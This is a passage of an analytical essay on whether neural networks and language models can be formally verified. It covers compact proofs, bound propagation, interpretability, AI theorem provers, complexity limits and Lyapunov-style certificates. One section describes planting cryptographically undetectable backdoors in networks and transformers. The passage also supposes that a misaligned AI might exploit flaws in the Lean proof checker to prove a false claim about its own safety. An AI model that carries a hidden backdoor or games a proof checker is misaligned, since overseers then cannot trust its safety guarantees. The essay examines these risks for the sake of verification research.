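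If the right token leads every other token by 0.5, an error bound that grows by 10% per layer is still small enough after 12 layers to guarantee that the right token wins. After 100 layers the bound is too large to guarantee this, even if the errors in the real network mostly cancel and total about 0.1.

A proof can use the smaller total only if it also shows that the errors cancel. The obvious way to show this is to calculate how the layers act together, but the proof was supposed to avoid that calculation. Gross and colleagues suspect that in many cases there is no short, understandable explanation for why such errors don't build up. They suggest that researchers might have to replace worst-case bounds with estimates of typical behavior, as ARC has done.

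### Proofs for networks with an MLP

In an ordinary transformer, the MLPs contain about two thirds of the weights in each layer. The proof is harder to shorten for the MLPs than for the rest of the network because they are nonlinear. When a network multiplies by two matrices in a row, a proof can replace them with their product. The proof can't do this if the network applies ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, between the two multiplications.

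*Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies one-layer transformers that add two numbers from 0 to 58 and keep the remainder after division by 59, so 50 + 20 gives 11. Attention is fixed to weigh both numbers equally, and an MLP with 512 neurons (the numbers that ReLU acts on) does the remaining computation. The trained networks answer all 3,481 possible inputs correctly.

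Earlier researchers had worked out what such an MLP computes by running it on every input. The network places each number a on a circle at the angle ka, for a few values of k. Averaging the points for a and b gives a point in the direction k(a + b)/2, and the MLP has to double that angle so that the network can read off the sum. Yip and colleagues explained how the MLP does it. With s = k(a + b)/2 and c a candidate answer, the neurons approximate the integral

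∫ ReLU[cos(s + φ)] · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ · cos(k(a + b − c)),

taken over a full circle. The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct answer. Each neuron supplies the height of the curve at one value of φ, and the weights supply a width, so the MLP adds up rectangles to approximate the area under a curve.

This lets the proof bound the error for every input by bounding it within each rectangle. The slope of the relevant curve never exceeds 2, whatever a, b and c are, so the curve can't move far from its height at φ within a narrow rectangle. Adding up the largest possible discrepancies across the rectangles gives the overall bound. The computation required grows with the number of neurons, and the proof never runs the MLP on a pair of numbers.

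For the network that the team examined most closely, the bound on the relative error was between 0.48 and 0.70, depending on k. The real error, found by trying every input, was between 0.03 and 0.05, so the bound was 11 to 16 times too high. Yip and colleagues explain that a surplus of rectangles in one place partly makes up for a shortage next to it, so errors partly cancel even within a single layer, but they know no quick way to calculate how much.

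Of 151 networks trained from different random starts, 100 had neurons that matched the explanation well enough for the team to calculate bounds. The rectangles approximated the integral closely in 82% of the cases the team checked in those networks, where a case is one value of k in one network. The median bound in these cases was 0.40.

These bounds cover only one step of the calculation, so they don't establish the network's accuracy. For one value of k, an answer that is five too high gets 99.4% of the correct answer's score. The network distinguishes the two by combining several values of k, so a proof of accuracy would also have to track the errors through that combination.

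### When two networks learn different solutions

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) did obtain accuracy bounds for networks with ReLU in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*. Each network takes two rearrangements of five cards and must output the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing one after the other. Five cards can be rearranged in 120 ways, so there are 14,400 possible inputs.

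The proof uses a symmetry. In an idealized version of the network, a candidate answer's score depends only on how it differs from the right answer, whichever two rearrangements are the input. If the idealized network is right about one pair, it is therefore right about all 14,400, so a single run is enough to check it. The proof then bounds how far the real network's scores can differ from the ideal ones. For example, if the right answer leads by 10 in the idealized network and these differences can reduce that lead by at most 4, the right answer still wins by at least 6 in the real network.

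For a network with m neurons, enumeration takes time proportional to m · 120³, and this proof takes time proportional to m · 120². The formulas suggest a 120-fold speedup, but on networks this small the measured time fell only from 2.20 seconds to 0.75.

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks, all perfectly accurate, and proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of them. For about half of the 100, the bound was close to 0%, and the average over all of them was 50.4%. Many of the networks with low bounds had learned something slightly different from the idealized version. In some, a quantity that should be constant varied from neuron to neuron. Others lacked some of the neurons that the symmetry requires. Among the 55 networks with neither defect, the average bound was 91.7%.

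An interpretability researcher can count this as a success, because the proof exposed gaps in an explanation that otherwise looked complete. It is less welcome to someone who wants guarantees, because two networks with the same design, task and accuracy can need different proofs, so a developer who retrains a model may have to start the analysis again.

| Network | Possible inputs | Growth, enumeration | Growth, proof | Proved | True value |
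|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest of four (Gross and colleagues, cubic) | 16,777,216 | v^(k+1)·kd | v³k² | accuracy of 95.3% | 99.92% |
| Addition with remainder (Yip and colleagues) | 3,481 | inputs × MLP weights | MLP weights + inputs | error below 0.48 to 0.70 | 0.03 to 0.05 |
| Combining rearrangements (Wu and colleagues) | 14,400 | m · 120³ | m · 120² | accuracy of 50.4% | 100% |

All three tasks have exact mathematical rules, and each network has a single layer. The bounds for the model that writes children's stories remain too loose to use, and no study has yet shown a useful compact proof for a deep network trained on real text.

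### What general-purpose verifiers do about it

Other verifiers need no explanation of the particular network. Most of them use bound propagation, which pushes a whole set of inputs through the layers at once. Its simplest form uses the ranges described earlier, which tend to become too wide. Better tools also keep upper and lower limits that are linear functions of the input.

Suppose a network adds the outputs of two neurons, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), where x is between −1 and 1. The sum is the absolute value of x, so it is at most 1. If the verifier tracks only the range of each neuron, it finds that each lies between 0 and 1, so its upper bound on the sum is 2. If it instead bounds each neuron by a straight line in x, ReLU(x) is at most (1 + x)/2 and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. When it adds these bounds, x cancels and the upper bound is exactly 1.

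This recovers some of the cancellation that ranges lose, but each line only approximates a curve, and the gaps between lines and curves build up over the layers. Attention adds more gaps because it multiplies varying quantities and uses exponentials. A verifier can narrow a gap by splitting a neuron into two cases, one where its input is negative and one where it isn't. The MLPs of the smallest GPT-2 have 36,864 neurons. They use a smoother curve than ReLU, but even with ReLU, splitting every neuron for a single token would give 2^36,864 cases, or about 10^11,097, far more than the number of full-length prompts.

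Verifiers avoid most of this splitting when the set of inputs is small, because most neurons then stay on one side of zero. This lets them handle surprisingly large networks. In 2022, VNN-COMP, the field's annual contest, included the image classifier VGG-16, which has 138 million weights, slightly more than the smallest GPT-2. The guarantees covered small changes to the pixels of a given picture. A guarantee for every prompt would have to cover every token at every position, so few neurons would stay on one side of zero and the gaps would be wide from the first layer.

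Whether a verifier can handle a network therefore depends more on the width of the input set and the number of layers it passes through than on the number of weights.

### How much of a language model anyone can explain

Compact proofs need explanations that leave very little out. A few years ago, the leading hope was the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite a model's internal numbers as a sum of a few recognisable features, plus a remainder. Bushnaq (2024) pointed out in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that when researchers replaced a language model's numbers at one layer with this sum, omitting the remainder, its predictions typically became as bad as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. An explanation of the whole model would need such replacements at many layers.

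That remainder would be a far bigger problem for a proof than the noise in the max-of-K networks. Gross and colleagues had to bound a part of the network that barely affects accuracy. Here, much of the model's performance depends on the unexplained part, and a proof would have to assume that this part has the worst possible effect.

The largest interpretability teams have since moved away from complete explanations. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Smith and seven colleagues describe how Google DeepMind's team shifted during 2025 from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that bear directly on making advanced AI go well. Anthropic's team had for years aimed mainly to understand fully how networks work by breaking them into interpretable components. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now favours work likely to help with safety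 immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

Lindsey argues largely from urgency. Newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so people need ways to monitor them from the inside, and when a model misbehaves, people need to investigate what it was thinking. Lindsey also grants that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has been difficult to achieve. A monitor can be useful while missing most of a model's internal activity, but a compact proof can't leave any of it out. The shift therefore takes people and money away from the kind of research that compact proofs depend on.

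In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay for the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of weights. Many researchers had concluded that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neuron, partly because almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an old image classifier, made sense. Cammarata blames ordinary flaws in the classifier's design. With later improvements to the architecture, and the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. He offers the wider claim about networks as a working hypothesis.

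*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tested whether single neurons in open language models are useful for safety work. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than a classifier trained on labelled examples. They also helped auditors find behavior hidden in a model through further training, which suggests the neurons' apparent meanings are real enough to act on.

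Being able to interpret a neuron is not enough to prove a bound. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) cites a Goodfire result in which removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised a model's loss, the average error in its predictions, by only 2.9%. This is strong evidence that a small part of the network accounts for most of the model's performance on ordinary text. But the 2.9% is an average, and a proof that covers every input must allow for the largest combined effect the weak activations could have. Suppose there are 10,000 activations and each of the weakest 9,200 can change a token's score by up to 0.001. If the signs of these changes are random, the total effect will typically be below 0.1. If they all have the same sign, it can reach 9.2, which could easily change which token ranks first.

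The description of a neuron has a similar weakness. "Active on medical text" may be right for nearly every passage a researcher looks at, but a proof must bound how active the neuron can become on every other text, including strings an attacker designed to activate it.

### Training networks to be easier to verify

Developers could train a network so that its unexplained parts stay small. Researchers working on compact proofs have considered fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished network, as one remedy for compounding errors.

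Because the error bound is a product, shrinking every factor reduces it quickly. In the max-of-K network, the bound of 97 is the product of the sizes of four remainders. If fine-tuning halved each remainder, the bound would fall by a factor of 2⁴ = 16, to about 6. That is less than one step of size, so the useful method in the table that needs the least computation would become nearly as good as the one that multiplies some of the matrices. In a deeper network with more factors, halving each one would reduce the bound by an even larger factor.

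The experiments with rearrangements give the idea some support. Among the networks that Wu and colleagues could not certify, those in which the quantity that was supposed to be constant varied also had higher losses and larger weights, which suggests that training had settled on a worse solution. Better training would probably have produced more networks that fit the proof on that task. Cammarata's result for InceptionV1 also supports the idea, since changes that engineers made to improve performance made the network easier to understand.

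Evidence from image recognition is more mixed. In 2018 Sven Gowal and others at DeepMind trained classifiers by pushing a range around each picture through the network and penalising the worst result in the final range. The networks learned weights that kept the ranges narrow, so even this simple method could certify them. On a standard set of small colour pictures, a verifier could certify about a third of the test pictures against fairly large changes to each pixel. But the network classified only about half of the unaltered pictures correctly, whereas ordinary networks get more than nine in ten right.

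Laker Newhouse and others tried a related approach on transformers in 2025. They limited the weights throughout training so that they could always certify a Lipschitz bound on the model's sensitivity. One of their larger language models, with about 145 million weights and a low certified bound, predicted the next token of internet text correctly about 21% of the time, compared with 39% for an ordinary model. To match the ordinary model, they had to let the bound rise above 10^260. The model's real sensitivity is almost certainly far smaller, but a verifier that relies on the certified bound could not rule out that an immeasurably small change to the input would completely change the output.

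## Whether short proofs exist, and whether AI theorem provers could find them

Gross and colleagues devised each of their proof strategies by hand, and nobody could do the same for a network with trillions of weights. Tegmark and Omohundro expect AI to do this work, since people would need to trust only the program that checks the proofs. Their argument has become much stronger since they made it in 2023, because AI systems now prove theorems that mathematicians had tried for decades to prove. However, even a perfect theorem prover can find a short proof only if one exists.

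### What AI provers have found

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released full or partial solutions to 372 open problems in mathematics, out of about 4,000 it had given a model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that 42% came with a complete proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. They estimate that each result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000 in computation.

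Later that month, an OpenAI model proved in eight pages that Landau–Siegel zeros do not exist. Such zeros would have disturbed the expected distribution of prime numbers. Mathematicians soon cut the proof to five pages, according to a Chinese news report, 新智元's *OpenAI破译数论百年悬案，揭开P≠NP重大线索！千禧年神题逼近了* (2026).

On November 20, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced that the company's models had proved the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a much stronger statement about prime numbers. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that the Lean proof is 17.4 million lines long.

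Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a proof that VP ≠ VNP, a 1979 conjecture about the limits of computation. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Computers can calculate the determinant of a large table quickly, using relatively few additions and multiplications. The theorem implies that comparably few additions and multiplications are not enough to calculate the permanent. Anthropic's proof has 73,000 lines of Lean and OpenAI's has 440,000, according to 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026).

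This record supports the optimists in two ways. A computer can check a proof of 17.4 million lines, so a proof about a network could be usable even if it were far too long for a person to read. And experts searched for decades before a five-page proof about Landau–Siegel zeros was found, so the fact that nobody has found a short proof about a language model is weak evidence that none exists, especially since far fewer people have looked.

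The theorems take only a few lines to state, whereas a claim about a particular language model includes all of its weights, and nobody knows in advance whether it is true. Mathematicians have good reasons to believe the Riemann hypothesis, but the claim "this model never helps with a cyberattack" is probably false of every current model, and no prover can prove a false claim.

Using AI to certify AI also requires a more reliable proof checker. Aaronson notes that past bugs in Lean's kernel, the core program that checks proofs, allowed proofs that 0 = 1. He thinks a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit Lean's remaining flaws to prove something false, although he sees no sign that this has happened. A misaligned model that had to prove its own safety might have such a motive. People would also have to confirm that the statement proved in Lean is the one they care about,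 since Lean checks only the steps of the proof.

### A logic formula inside a network

In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues proved that checking ReLU networks is as hard as a famous problem in logic. Their paper introduced Reluplex, an early verifier for such networks. The problem, called 3-SAT, is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause of a formula. For example, take

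(a or b or c) and (not a or not b or c) and (a or not b or not c).

Write 1 for true and 0 for false. One neuron can detect when an input breaks a clause:

| Clause | Neuron | Inputs for which it outputs 1 |
|---|---|---|
| a or b or c | ReLU(1 − a − b − c) | a = 0, b = 0, c = 0 |
| not a or not b or c | ReLU(a + b − c − 1) | a = 1, b = 1, c = 0 |
| a or not b or not c | ReLU(b + c − a − 1) | a = 0, b = 1, c = 1 |

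Each neuron outputs 0 for all other inputs. If the network adds the three neurons' outputs, the result is the number of broken clauses. Suppose the specification requires this result to be at least 1 for every input. The input a = 1, b = 0, c = 0 breaks no clause and gives 0, so it is a bad input, meaning one that violates the specification.

Five more clauses are possible using all three variables, each with a different placement of "not". If the formula includes all eight clauses, each input breaks exactly one, so the output is always 1 and the network meets the specification. Trying all eight inputs confirms this, but with 300 variables there would be about 2 × 10^90 inputs to try.

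Any 3-SAT formula translates into a network in this way, with one neuron per clause. A verifier that quickly settled every claim about ReLU networks would therefore quickly solve every 3-SAT problem. (Katz and colleagues allowed inputs between 0 and 1 as well, which requires some extra neurons.)

3-SAT is in NP, the class of problems for which every yes answer has short evidence that a computer can check quickly. For 3-SAT, the evidence is a satisfying choice of values. "Short" and "quickly" mean that the length and the time grow no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. 3-SAT is also NP-complete, so a quick method for solving it would give a quick method for every problem in NP. The class P contains the problems that a computer can solve quickly without being given the evidence. Whether P equals NP was still open on December 5, 2026.

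### When there is no bad input to show

A bad input is a short proof that a network is unsafe, because anyone can run the network on it and check the output. A universal guarantee requires showing that no bad input exists, and there is no equally obvious short proof of that. Claims of this kind belong to a complexity class called coNP.

Whether short proofs exist and whether a machine can find them quickly are separate open problems that are easy to confuse. The first is NP versus coNP. Stephen Cook and Robert Reckhow showed in the 1970s that a proof system with short proofs for all true claims of this kind exists if and only if NP = coNP. The second is P versus NP, which grew out of a question the logician Kurt Gödel raised in a 1956 letter to John von Neumann about how fast a machine could find a proof of a given length n.

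| If | Does every true claim that a network has no bad input have a short proof? | Is there a quick general method for finding these proofs? |
|---|---|---|
| P = NP | Yes | Yes |
| P ≠ NP but NP = coNP | Yes | No |
| NP ≠ coNP | No | No |

Most computer scientists expect the last row to be true. In that case, some safe networks have no short proof of safety in any sound system, so a better theorem prover would not help with them. In late November, Aaronson put his confidence that P ≠ NP at 96% in the post *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*. He also described the VP ≠ VNP proofs and wondered whether a proof of P ≠ NP might follow within days or a year. Such a proof would rule out the first row but would not show which of the other two is true.

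The length of the shortest proof also depends on the proof system. For example, if n + 1 pigeons share n holes, some hole contains at least two. A one-sentence counting argument proves this. But certain weak proof systems need exponentially long proofs when the claim is written as a logic formula with a variable for each pairing of pigeon and hole. Programs that solve logic formulas by splitting them into cases mostly reason in a weak system of this kind. When such a program fails to prove a guarantee about a network, a short proof may still exist in a stronger system such as Lean.

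Researchers know very little about the limits of strong proof systems. Even for AC0[p]-Frege, a system of intermediate strength, nobody has proved that any true formulas need very long proofs, according to Go Check Yourself's *Complexity theory and proof complexity* (2026), a website that tracks open problems. Most experts expect that some networks have no short proofs, but nobody can yet name a family of ReLU networks, each with a fixed number of inputs, and prove that Lean has no short proofs about it.

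AI has already overturned one common belief about these problems, the exponential time hypothesis, which OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted in October 2026. The hypothesis was that any method for 3-SAT with n variables must take at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed c above zero. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a method whose exponent grows more slowly than n. The method is deterministic, so the record of a run that finds no satisfying values is a proof that there are none. Every unsatisfiable formula therefore has a proof shorter than researchers had thought possible, at least once n is large enough.

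Stefan Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that OpenAI's algorithm is just an exhaustive search for any formula with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses, a number with 39,457 digits. No computer could store a formula large enough for the algorithm to do anything else. OpenAI's result removes the basis for many theorems about how long verification must take, but it doesn't shorten any proof that anyone could write down.

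### Results about idealised transformers

Researchers have also asked whether any text makes a given transformer respond in a given way. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) study this question in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* for encoders, which read a whole text and accept or reject it. If acceptance stands for a violation, a proof that the encoder accepts no text guarantees that no input causes a violation.

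Pascal Bergsträßer, Ryan Cotterell and Anthony Lin studied a different idealisation in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025). In their transformers, each attention head takes information from exactly one position in the text, where an ordinary head takes a weighted average over many. The table gives the difficulty of deciding whether any text is a bad input:

| Transformers covered | Texts covered | Difficulty |
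|---|---|---|
| Encoders that attend only to the highest-scoring positions, with expressive scoring rules | Any length | Undecidable |
| The same, with a number of digits that grows with the logarithm of the length | Any length | Undecidable |
| Encoders whose numbers have a fixed number of digits | Any length | Decidable, but NEXPTIME-hard in some cases |
| Encoders of all these kinds | Up to n tokens | NP-complete or NEXPTIME-complete, depending on how n is written |
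| One position per attention head (Bergsträßer and colleagues) | Any length | EXPSPACE-complete |

"Undecidable" means that no program gives the right answer for every such transformer, however long it runs. In effect, these transformers can check whether a text is a correct record of a computation, and the record can be as long as necessary. The classes NEXPTIME and EXPSPACE include problems far harder than any in NP. So some true guarantees about the transformers that Bergsträßer and colleagues studied have no short proof, and this conclusion doesn't depend on any unproved assumption.

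These results do not directly cover GPT-2 or Kimi K3, because real models have a maximum context length, store numbers with limited precision and spread their attention over many tokens. The closest match is the fourth row, which limits inputs to n tokens. That row gives two difficulties because the size of the limit can be measured in two ways. Kimi K3's context length, 1,048,576, takes only seven digits to write, but a bad input could be a million tokens long, which is exponentially longer than those digits. If we instead measure difficulty against the number of tokens, the problem is NP-complete. A bad prompt is then short evidence of a violation, as before, but there may be no short proof that no bad prompt exists.

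Bergsträßer and colleagues also prove that a transformer can describe some sets of texts far more compactly than any finite automaton can, by a doubly exponential factor in the most extreme cases. This is a bad sign for Agarwal and colleagues' proposal to replace a transformer with an automaton, unless the automaton only has to approximate the transformer or the transformer happens to be simple.

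### Networks that hide their bad inputs

The hardness results show that difficult networks exist, but not that anyone would encounter one. Cryptography can be used to make them deliberately. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues showed that a dishonest trainer could deliver a network with a backdoor, a hidden way to change its output, that the customer cannot feasibly detect.

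The backdoor has two versions. In the first, the customer can run the network but not read its weights, and the backdoor is secure if digital signatures are. The second is secure even when the customer reads every weight, but it applies only to certain simple networks that combine a layer of random features with a trained output. The trainer tampers only with the random numbers. If a particular cryptographic assumption is true, no efficient test can distinguish the result from an honestly trained network.

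The second version also limits what anyone can prove about honest networks. Suppose an efficient, sound verifier could certify a reasonable share of them as free of bad inputs. Because it is sound, it would never certify a network with a backdoor. Its verdicts would then distinguish honest networks from backdoored ones, which the assumption rules out. So an efficient, sound verifier must fail to certify almost all honest networks, even those that have no bad inputs.

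This limits the search for proofs, but a safe network might still have a short proof of safety that nobody can find from the weights alone. An honest trainer could help by drawing the random numbers used in training from a public source and publishing a record of the training, which would show that nobody tampered with the numbers. But the customer would then be relying on facts about how the network was trained, and even without tampering, a network can behave badly on some inputs.

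In 2024, Alkis Kalavasis and colleagues extended the idea to language models and to networks whose developers have scrambled their inner workings. The same year, Andis Draguns and colleagues built cryptographic backdoors into transformers so that even someone with full access to the weights could not feasibly find the trigger.

All these results depend on cryptographic assumptions, and AI has been used to attack cryptography. In July 2026, an Anthropic model took 60 hours to find an attack that effectively halved the key strength of HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page. The attack hardly affects the first kind of backdoor, because that backdoor can use any secure signature scheme.

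A second, more relevant result is a quantum algorithm that Anthropic published on November 30. In theory, it solves the mathematics behind two American encryption standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, faster than any earlier method. Both standards rely on problems from the same family as learning with errors, the problem of recovering hidden numbers from many equations that each contain a small random error. Goldwasser and colleagues' second version relies on a close relative of that problem. Otto (2026) reports in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that, on the versions of the standards in use, the algorithm is far slower than known attacks. A review group of 21 cryptographers calculated that it would need a number of quantum operations at least 302 digits long.

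Nothing the laboratories have published has therefore overturned the assumptions, though confidence in them is somewhat lower. Anthropic is now less sure of the two standards over the long run, and the review group thinks it is reasonable to expect the attack to improve.

Unpublished work might change this. Basu and Sabin (2026) report in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* that Aaronson is "virtually certain" that AI companies are holding back major cryptographic results. In early December, the news feed AIAIAI.FYI's *Math* carried a Washington Post report of official American warnings about an unpublished AI discovery, and labeled the report "rumor". If someone breaks these assumptions, a backdoor of this kind would lose its protection, which would help people who inspect networks, though the break would also harm banks.

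### Whether trained networks are hard cases

The usual reply is that hardness theorems concern the worst possible network, which training does not aim to produce. Experience with logic formulas supports this. Although 3-SAT is NP-complete, solvers routinely settle formulas with millions of variables that come from checking chips and software, because those formulas have a structure that solvers can exploit. Solvers still fail on some carefully chosen formulas with a few hundred variables.

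There is also reason to doubt that ordinary training would produce a cryptographic lock by accident. Training improves a network in small steps, and each one must usually reduce the error a little. A function that recognises one secret string is useless until it is nearly complete, so the early steps towards it would not reduce the error.

But a network without a lock can also be hard to prove things about. Gross and colleagues suspect that the way small errors cancel in their networks often has no short explanation. If they are right, the difficulty comes from a lack of structure, which ordinary training can easily produce.

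The prompt can also introduce a hard problem, whatever the weights are like. Suppose a developer begins every conversation with a fixed formula of 300 variables and tells the model to print a certain word only if the user's message gives values that satisfy it. If the model follows this instruction perfectly, proving that no user can make it print the word amounts to proving that the formula has no solution. Few developers would write such a prompt, but the more reliably a model follows arbitrary instructions, the more kinds of hard problem people can pose to it this way.

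An experiment could provide much better evidence than these analogies. Researchers could train networks of increasing depth and width on the same task, then give an AI prover each network's weights and a fixed budget per network. The reply would gain support if the proofs grew only modestly with network size while the proved bounds stayed close to the true values. The researchers would need to train several networks of each size, because Wu and colleagues got very different bounds for equally accurate networks. They should also plant triggers in some networks, to check that the prover certifies the clean ones and not the others.

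AI provers make the experiment far easier to run than it was when people had to devise every proof. If systems that can prove the Riemann hypothesis could not prove a useful bound for a small model that writes children's stories, I would take that as substantial evidence that short proofs don't exist for larger models, though the Landau–Siegel case is a reason not to treat it as conclusive.

Even if short proofs exist, they can't be arbitrarily short. A proof about a particular network usually has to use its weights, because a proof that didn't use a weight would hold whatever value that weight had. Most properties worth proving would become false under some change to a weight. Exceptions include the guarantee that GPT-2 never ranks a penalised token first, which uses only the last part of the network, and the proof about the water pump, which uses no weights.

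If a Lean proof devoted one line to each of Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights, it would be about 160,000 times as long as the proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis. But a computer can read the weights quickly, and one operation per weight would take only about as much computation as running the model on 13 tokens. A practical proof would probably have two parts, like the proofs by Gross and colleagues. Lean would check a general argument that a program always returns a valid bound, and the program would then run on the weights at full speed. People would have to trust the computer that ran the program, or find some way to check the run.

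AI provers are best suited to the general argument, since it resembles ordinary mathematics. But a valid argument can still give a useless bound. For example, a program that always returns 0% as its lower bound on accuracy is always correct. To get a good bound for a particular model, the prover has to find structure in that model's weights.

### Certificates that are easy to check

Engineers who work on control systems have a well-developed form of short evidence. A Lyapunov function assigns a number to every state of a system, and the number falls at each step until the system reaches its target. Suppose two numbers, x and y, describe how far a machine is from its target, and at each step the new x is the old y and the new y is half the old x. Someone watching only x could see it rise, for instance from 0 to 1 if the machine starts at x = 0, y = 1. But take

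V = x² + 2y².

After one step, V becomes y² + 2(x/2)² = y² + x²/2, exactly half its previous value. This one line of algebra holds for all of the infinitely many starting points and at every step, so the machine always approaches its target. After 20 steps, V is less than a millionth of its original value.

When a neural network controls a machine, it may be impossible to write down a suitable V by hand. Engineers can instead train a second network to serve as V. Ammann counts on such neural certificates in ARIA's programme for systems like power grids, where an ordinary proof may be infeasible. The training doesn't need to be rigorous, because a verifier afterwards checks that V falls at every step from every state.

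That check must also prove a claim about all inputs to a neural network, so the hardness results apply to it too. It is still often feasible because a few numbers describe the machine's state, and similar states lead to similar next states. A verifier can divide the possible states into small boxes and check each box as a whole.

Certificates can also handle chance, and this version fits a language model exactly. Let s be a text, let P(t | s) be the probability that the model adds token t to it, and write st for the longer text. Suppose a function V never goes below zero and satisfies

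V(s) ≥ 1 for every harmful text s

V(s) ≥ Σₜ P(t | s) · V(st) for every other text s.

The second condition means that V does not rise on average as the model writes. A harmful text has a V of at least 1, so the probability that the model ever produces a harmful text from a given prompt is at most the V of that prompt. If the prompt's V is 0.001, the chance of a harmful reply is at most 1 in 1,000. When a user can also add text, V must not rise whatever the user types.

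A function with these properties always exists, because the true probability of harm has them, but writing one compactly and checking it is hard. BEAVER in effect builds such a function for one prompt by assigning 1 to every answer it has not resolved. Covering every prompt to GPT-2 would require the second condition to hold for about 10^4814 texts, and the transformer computes the probabilities in that condition.

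Nobody knows how to check those texts in large groups, the way engineers check boxes of states. Adding the word "not" can reverse a request's meaning, so similar-looking texts may need very different values of V. A verifier could instead group texts by the model's internal numbers, but the ranges would again become too wide to rule anything out. The first condition also needs an exact definition of a harmful text, which no theorem prover can supply.
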